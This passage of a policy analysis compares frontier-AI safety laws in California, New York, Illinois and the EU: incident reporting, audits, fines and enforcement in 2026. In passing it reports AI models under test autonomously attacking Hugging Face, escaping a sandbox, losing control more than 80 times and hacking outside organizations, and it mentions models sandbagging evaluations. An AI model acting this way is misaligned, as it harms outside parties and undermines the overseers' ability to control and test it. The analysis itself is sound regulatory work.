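OpenAI's compliance with SB 53 had already been questioned before the Hugging Face attack. In February, a watchdog group alleged that the company had violated the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). SB 53 is meant to allow this kind of scrutiny, in which an outside group compares a release with the developer's published framework. But as ARI had pointed out, the state has no systematic way to settle such a dispute. No penalty under the act appears to have followed from this allegation or any other in 2026.

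There is no public count of incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has set up a confidential channel for incident reports and summaries of internal risk, but its own first annual summary is not due until 2027. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office must leave out of that summary anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

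The summaries of internal risk may have been a better way for the state to learn about the Hugging Face case, because the models involved included an unreleased one. However, a developer has to send a summary only if it has made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule can reward companies for doing fewer or less rigorous assessments, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for them.

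At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Developers do publish safety frameworks, so she was probably referring to how little the state can verify. In September Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident that SB 53 had not brought to light, in which the company's models had hijacked a German website in May.

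### Coverage, detail and triage

In November the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, its guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Singer and colleagues identify three early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how to sort urgent information about incidents from routine information. They also want better reporting of serious incidents, and they want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors have since taken related jobs, including one at the Office of Emergency Services and one at Anthropic.

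SB 53 already applied to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so covering more companies would not have brought the known attacks of 2026 to the state's attention. The law needed to cover more kinds of events.

The detail of a framework determines whether anyone can show that a developer has broken it. Almost any monitoring would satisfy a promise to monitor models appropriately, but an investigator can check whether a company kept a promise that staff will review every alert within a day. More detailed frameworks would make disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex easier to resolve, but the risk of a fine gives each company a reason to stay vague.

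Triage matters most if California widens the duty to report. More than 80 losses of control at one company would be a lot for a state office to examine, and many may have been trivial. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring brief reports on a broad range of events and keeping the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. Companies could group less urgent incidents into periodic reports. This seems a sensible way to avoid leaving incidents unreported without overwhelming the office, if its staff can recognize a serious case from a short summary.

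### A failed test or a first revision

SB 53 arguably failed its first test. Its defenders can answer that the attack injured nobody and that the legislature deliberately set a high bar. Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no developer had met the reporting thresholds when the act passed. But one aim of the act is to gather evidence for later laws. An autonomous attack on another company by models under test is that kind of evidence, and SB 53 gave the state no right to receive it.

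The public learned about the attack from other sources. According to the broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without outside help, and OpenAI realized only days later that its tests were the source. OpenAI then disclosed its role voluntarily, and METR and Redwood added detail with OpenAI's permission. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from the attorney general's investigation. A broader reporting duty might have helped earlier if it had covered the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May.

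Some evidence supports the more favorable reading, that SB 53 started a cycle in which incidents expose gaps and legislators close them. The act gave the August hearing a specific definition to examine, and within two weeks a company that had lobbied against the bill was asking for a stronger version. Without the statute, the argument would have been about whether to have a reporting rule at all.

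The act provides only a weak mechanism for revision. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update its definitions by regulation, but the final version lets the Department of Technology only make recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said these recommendations concern which companies the act covers, but the problem in 2026 was which incidents it covers.

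SB 53 did not provide the warning, and the pressure to revise it came mainly from disclosures it did not require. Its failure is therefore clearer than the cycle of disclosure and revision. Legislators can still act on what they learned, but a bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after the attack.

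## Did New York and Illinois make the rules stricter or weaker than California's?

The New York and Illinois laws take most of their text from California's SB 53 and are usually stricter where they differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California allows 15 days. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois's audits start a year later. New York's legislature had first passed a much tougher bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to replace it.

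### New York's first version

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and had more in common with the vetoed SB 1047 than with SB 53. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), it applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered smaller models trained using a larger one, a method called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

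The bill banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or crimes that a model committed on its own. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance. Developers also had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could ask a court to order a company to change its conduct.

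Developers had to report some incidents even if nobody was injured. A reportable incident could be a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls, provided it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The attack on Hugging Face would have fitted this definition more easily than SB 53's, because nobody would have needed to prove deception. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack showed an increased risk of mass casualties.

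Some accounts say the bill also requires an annual independent audit, among them the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The text that passed in June contains no audit clause. These accounts may be based on an earlier draft.

### The chapter amendment

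Because a New York governor cannot rewrite a policy bill, one who dislikes part of it may sign it on the condition that the legislature changes it in its next session. This arrangement is called a chapter amendment, as Littler's *New York Legislature Introduces Chapter Amendment* explains. The change is a separate bill with its own number. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) describes the deal as, to the group's knowledge, a handshake agreement. If lawmakers had not passed the promised changes, the original RAISE Act would have remained law.

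Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, eight days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, instead points to the technology industry's push for changes, which the sponsors had resisted. Both explanations could be true, and by then Hochul could also borrow from California's finished statute.

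Lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after signature, or around March 19. By that count, the tougher version was in force for about a week, which was too short to affect anyone.

The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the original article. The new version dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, and the clause on court orders. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the cap as $1 million per violation, which is correct only for the first.)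 New York adopted SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident nearly word for word, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have gone unreported there too.

The amendment replaced the $100 million computing-cost test with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue, which loosens the rules for some companies and tightens them for others. Suppose a young company spends $150 million training its first frontier model and earns $50 million a year. Under the original act, it would have had every duty. Under the amended act, it has to provide only a short transparency report, incident reports and honest statements, and faces no civil penalty under the act for failing to do so. Now suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue spends $60 million training a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations. If that is its only large model, the original act would not have covered it, but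 the amended act covers it in full. As computing gets cheaper, the old cost test would have excluded more and more such models.

### What New York kept and added

New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents from its first version. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. As in California, a developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority to an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

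The new text also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. The large developers share the office's running costs.

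The office can also write rules, and it may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. This could be New York's most important departure from SB 53, since California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York could try to require reports of near misses without passing another law. A developer might then argue in court that the office had gone beyond the statute's narrow definition of an incident, and it is hard to say who would win.

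New York protects whistleblowers less than California does because its amended act does not ban retaliation. Technology workers can still report dangerous AI development through a portal run by the attorney general's office, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*.

The office, known as DIGIT, had little time to prepare. On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, a former compliance chief at an AI security company who will oversee the rollout as deputy director. By mid-November the office had opened registration, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced an AI enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

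### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 on May 27, 2026, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follow California's, and the deadlines and fines match New York's. The new element is an annual audit. California had proposed audits in SB 1047, which was vetoed, and later cut them from SB 53.

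A large frontier developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published in redacted form. The developer may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or restricting notes and copies. These limits make sense for material that a foreign government or a competitor would like to steal, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to support a critical finding.

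After the audit, the lead auditor signs a report that states whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. The report must describe any material deviations, give the developer's reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply.

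The Illinois audit systematically checks whether developers keep their promises, a check that California's SB 53 lacks. It also goes further than METR and Redwood Research could at OpenAI, because an auditor must examine internal controls whether or not the company agrees.

But the auditor compares a company's conduct mainly with its own framework, so a developer that promised little can pass easily. The statute also limits the audit to section 10, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports, internal risk and misleading statements, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so an auditor would not have to check whether the state received every report it was owed. The auditor could still check whether a developer followed its own procedure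 for handling incidents, because the framework must describe one.

### When the Illinois duties begin

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it delays two of its main duties until 2028. From the effective date, for example, a company that already trains frontier models and earned $800 million in 2026 must have a disclosure statement on file and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It must also begin its transparency reports and summaries of internal risk in 2027, because the act sets no later date for them.

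The company must have a framework on January 1, 2028, the same day the audit requirement begins. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes a large frontier developer at the start of 2028, but the audit requirement doesn't apply to it until 90 days later, on March 31. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well into 2028 or later. The state's first report on incidents is due by January 1, 2029.

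Because of the delay, a large developer's transparency reports in 2027 must summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This gap should matter little in practice, because the same companies have had to publish frameworks in California since January 2026. It would matter more if California repealed SB 53 or a court struck it down.

Illinois also protects more whistleblowers than California. Its new act protects the same narrow group of employees as California's SB 53, but the state's general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. An engineer without a safety role would have that protection in Illinois but not in California. Few people may benefit, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all based in California.

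### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
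| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from January 2028 |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |

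In all three states only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Both the New York and Illinois laws count as tightenings because each imposes a binding duty on frontier models in a state that had none, although neither was yet in force in early December 2026. Hochul signed New York's law on the understanding that the March amendment would cut it back, so it is more sensible to count the signature and the amendment as one step than to treat the amendment as a separate loosening.

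The three statutes overlap, so the extra burden on a company that already complies with SB 53 is mostly the faster reports, the disclosure statements, the fees and the audit.

### A national standard without Congress

Several observers think the three laws together amount to a national standard, or soon will. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) raises the possibility of a de facto standard in the absence of federal legislation, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model. The GW Regulatory Studies Center goes furthest, describing the laws as an apparently intentional set in which California provides transparency, New York provides an oversight office with incident reporting, and Illinois provides the audit. It thinks they are pulling American regulation toward the EU's AI Act.

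Copying is enough to explain most of the resemblance between the states' rules. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls New York's alignment with California an instance of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's lead. New York began with a very different bill, so the shared text doesn't prove that the states planned it.

The argument for a national standard is fairly strong because developers sell the same models across the country. A framework on a company's website can be read in any state, and an audit report published for Illinois will be available to customers, journalists and prosecutors everywhere. A company that must tell New York about an incident within 72 hours gains little by waiting 15 days to tell California. Companies will usually find it simplest to run one safety program that meets the strictest rule on each point, which in effect applies that rule to the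 whole country. Fines can also add up, since from 2028 a developer without a framework could owe up to $1 million in each of the three states for a first violation.

Some of the benefits stay within each state because incident reports are confidential and officials in other states have no right to them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The amended RAISE Act would help because it lets New York's office share reports with other public bodies at its discretion and keeps those reports exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law.

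The Trump administration calls the same development a patchwork. A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine America's "ability to lead in the global AI race". "Conflicting" is hard to justify for these three laws, since a developer can obey all of them at once. DLA Piper (2026) finds their scope and substance very similar apart from the audit. They still differ in many small ways. New York requires a new disclosure statement every two years and Illinois every year. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic, while Illinois omits the words "in detail". Even specialists lose track of the changes. In July 2026, Levi and colleagues still gave New York's repealed thresholds of $100 million and 100 people.

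The objection that state laws create a patchwork may become stronger with time. New York's office can write new rules, and each legislature can amend its own statute independently. If California broadened its definition of a critical safety incident, as OpenAI has asked, developers would face one definition there and another in New York and Illinois. More states could also pass laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks.

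Illinois repeated the gap in California's definition when it copied the law into SB 315, which Pritzker signed in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defense of the approach the three states share, but the legislatures of both California and New York had voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and none of the three laws contains such a ban.

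The audit, the strictest part of the supposed national standard, depends on one state, Illinois, and on a profession that hardly exists. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology consultancy, warned before the signing that there were not yet enough auditors to do this work at scale. Demand will be small at first, because few companies both train models of this size and earn more than $500 million a year. The lack of agreed standards may be a bigger problem than the shortage of auditors. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which are well established for company accounts but much less so for judging whether a developer controls a frontier model.

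Illinois has no register of approved auditors and no official test of competence. California might supply such a test, since its criteria for state-approved assessors under SB 813 are due on January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement begins. But developers need not choose a California-approved assessor for their Illinois audits. If a developer picks a weak auditor, the Illinois attorney general would probably have to persuade a court that the auditor lacked the competence the Illinois act requires.

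## Which AI rules did the European Union tighten, and which did it postpone?

The European Union brought the AI Act's rules on the most powerful AI models into effect on the schedule it had set in 2024, but postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI by 12 to 16 months. The amendment that postponed those rules also banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

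### Models and uses

The AI Act sets different rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks, and the finished products that companies build on them, which it calls AI systems. A model's developer has duties regardless of how customers use the model, while the duties for an AI system depend mostly on its use.

A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in the act's Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border control. It can also be high-risk as part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I.

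Suppose a company uses an OpenAI model to build and sell software that ranks job applicants. OpenAI already has to document the model and, if it is among the most capable, assess dangers such as its usefulness for cyberattacks. The software company will have to manage the risks of the ranking, including bias, and make sure a person can oversee it, but not until December 2027.

The EU applies its strictest model rules to models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable ones. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The act has no revenue threshold, so a start-up that trains a large enough model has the same basic duties as Google.

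### The duties and the code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Every provider, the act's term for a company that puts a model on the market, must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

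These duties came with a one-year grace period. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

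The act describes the duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a code of practice on how to meet them. The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show in some other way that it complies with its duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

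The act counts as a tightening because its duties would bind OpenAI and Google even if neither had signed the code. A purely voluntary code would not count, just as the Munich accord on elections does not.

### What the safety chapter asks of developers

Companies that sign the safety chapter make ten commitments, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

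A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will assess and limit systemic risks. It sends the full text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of the framework's approval. At least once a year, the company must review whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. California requires a similar document, but companies there must publish it and may redact parts.

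**Risk identification.** For every model, the company must examine four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers much of the first three but not mass manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. They write scenarios for how each risk they identify could arise, then estimate its probability and severity.

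The company next sets **acceptance criteria**, which define how much risk it will accept. For each of the four dangers, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, one tier might be exploiting known flaws in small programs, and the next might be breaking into a well-defended network without help. The company must say what safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will reach the next one. It must also leave a safety margin, because testers may have missed an ability and users may get around a safeguard.

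A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model where necessary, and repeat the assessment. SB 53 has no such requirement. The commitment resembles the bans on releasing unreasonably dangerous models that the legislatures of California and New York passed and later abandoned, except that the company decides what is unacceptable. A company could set lenient risk tiers, but it would have to justify them to a regulator that can read its full reasoning.

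Signatories to the code must test their models with at least state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. Weak tests can make a model look safer than it is, so testers must try to bring out its full abilities, using at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time to test it. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

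Qualified evaluators who don't depend on the company financially or managerially must also test the model. The company may skip this step if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

After release, the company must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with minimal safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow the rules on security and disclosure, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These evaluators test the model itself, whereas the auditor that Illinois will require from 2028 will mainly check whether a company kept its promises.

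The code gives examples of safeguards but doesn't prescribe a particular set. They include filtering training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. The safeguards a company chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

The code is more specific about security. Each company must name the attackers it is protecting its models against, and these must include capable criminals and insiders. The code describes the criminals as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its model must plan for that too. The code's definition of an insider includes an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The measures therefore include sandboxes, closed environments that a model should not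 be able to leave, although OpenAI's models got out of one in July 2026.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

The company must send the AI Office a report by the time it releases a model, explaining why the risks are acceptable and when that explanation would no longer hold. The report must include the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. Signatories have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so SB 53 is stricter about publication.

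### Incident deadlines

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office on a schedule that depends on the harm:

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
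| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The count starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model contributed. It then updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says this gives regulators "real-time visibility", which overstates the speed because the first report can arrive after two weeks.

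The five-day deadline applies even if no one is hurt, so it covers thefts of model weights that SB 53 leaves out. The attack on Hugging Face also fits the wording of this category, and OpenAI had signed the code. It is less clear whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Aleph Alpha and Mistral from Europe. Mistral signed even though its co-founder had earlier warned about the act.

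xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, complaining of legal uncertainty. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either. All of these companies still have to meet the act's duties for any model they put on the EU market.

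OpenAI and Google signed the code in the same year that they lobbied against SB 53, although the code is more demanding. The most likely explanation is that the EU's duties were already law. Signing offered a way to reduce the burden of complying with them, while defeating SB 53 would have avoided a new duty altogether. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that the companies wanted strict rules.

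### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to fix a problem or reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

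The percentage is the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million. California would have to prove hundreds of violations of SB 53 to collect a comparable amount in fines.

The AI Office opened a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on others' models to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office.

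On August 24 the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the firm had found the office very cooperative during the grace period, but that the office now expected providers to have their documentation ready. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to September 1.

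On September 11, a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about the attacks by OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was high time for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models." Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that a recall is the act's strongest measure and that the Commission had not publicly raised it over particular incidents before.

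Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. One question is whether the act covers models that escape from a test environment. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't cover unreleased models because it regulates models on the market. The Commission could answer that signatories of the voluntary code agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development, and that at least one model in the Hugging Face attack had been released. The second point seems stronger because it does not depend on how far a voluntary code can extend the law.

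In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group on AI risk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission could ask under the AI Act itself, whereas California got similar details from OpenAI only through an attorney general's investigation under other laws.

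The Commission had announced no fine or recall by early December, but four months is too short a time to conclude much from that. Draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) would give it five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

A staff shortage could be a more lasting problem. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, Pour Demain and others warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing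 power and test results.

### How the high-risk rules moved

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on November 19, 2025, as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law. Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026. The proposal would have delayed them until technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Companies rely on these standards to turn legal requirements, such as adequate accuracy, into specific engineering steps.

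In March 2026 the European Parliament asked for fixed dates instead, to make the law more predictable, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It chose December 2, 2027, for Annex III. Companies would know when to be ready, but the duties could no longer begin early if the standards arrived sooner.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political agreement on May 7. The European Commission welcomed it in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive. Parliament approved the final text on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The amendment entered into force on July 27, three days after publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Without it, most of the high-risk duties would have begun six days later.

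The text of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. It changed the main dates as follows:

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
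| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, and labeling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on nudification and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

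The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place. It removed the Commission's power to approve the code of practice through a formal implementing act, which had been one possible way to extend the code beyond its signatories. Companies that did not sign, such as Meta, have the same duties as before, so the change at most loosens what the Commission might have required later.

EU lawmakers kept the rules on frontier models when they could have weakened them. They had the act open for amendment for eight months, while Washington was attacking European regulation and removing its own, and they postponed other duties. If fear of losing the AI race had governed their choices, the frontier rules would have been an obvious place to start. One reason to be cautious about this inference is that most of the companies these rules affect are American, so Europeans may have seen little harm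 in strict rules. But Mistral, a French company, has to comply with the same duties on general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement. It gave the AI Office sole charge of supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities, whose resources vary, would otherwise have supervised many of these systems. The office can inspect business premises in the EU, seal records, and impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

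### The ban on nudification apps

Early in 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real people without their consent, and some of the images appeared to show children. The images spread on the social network X, which the Commission began investigating in January under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban in the Omnibus to worldwide outrage over the images. Parliament had included such a ban in its March amendments.

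Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A second prohibition covers child sexual abuse material. Both set different rules for the companies that supply a system and the people who use it.

A supplier breaks the law if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification and the supplier has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this and correct misuse. For example, a company that sells a general image generator with no filters could be in breach even if it never advertised nudity. A company that blocks such requests and repairs its filter when users get around it should be safe even if an occasional image gets through. A person or business that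 uses a system breaks the law only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, or edits to a picture that leave the person no more exposed than before. Police and researchers may still produce child abuse material when national law allows it, for example to test whether a system's safeguards work.

Like the act's other prohibitions, these carry a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the percentage for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. The ban is binding, new, in force and backed by penalties, so it is a clear tightening, although it had applied for only three days by December 5. It protects people from sexual abuse rather than from catastrophe and places little burden on legitimate developers, so it is weaker evidence than the frontier rules of whether governments will regulate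 when they fear losing a race.

### Is a delay a loosening?

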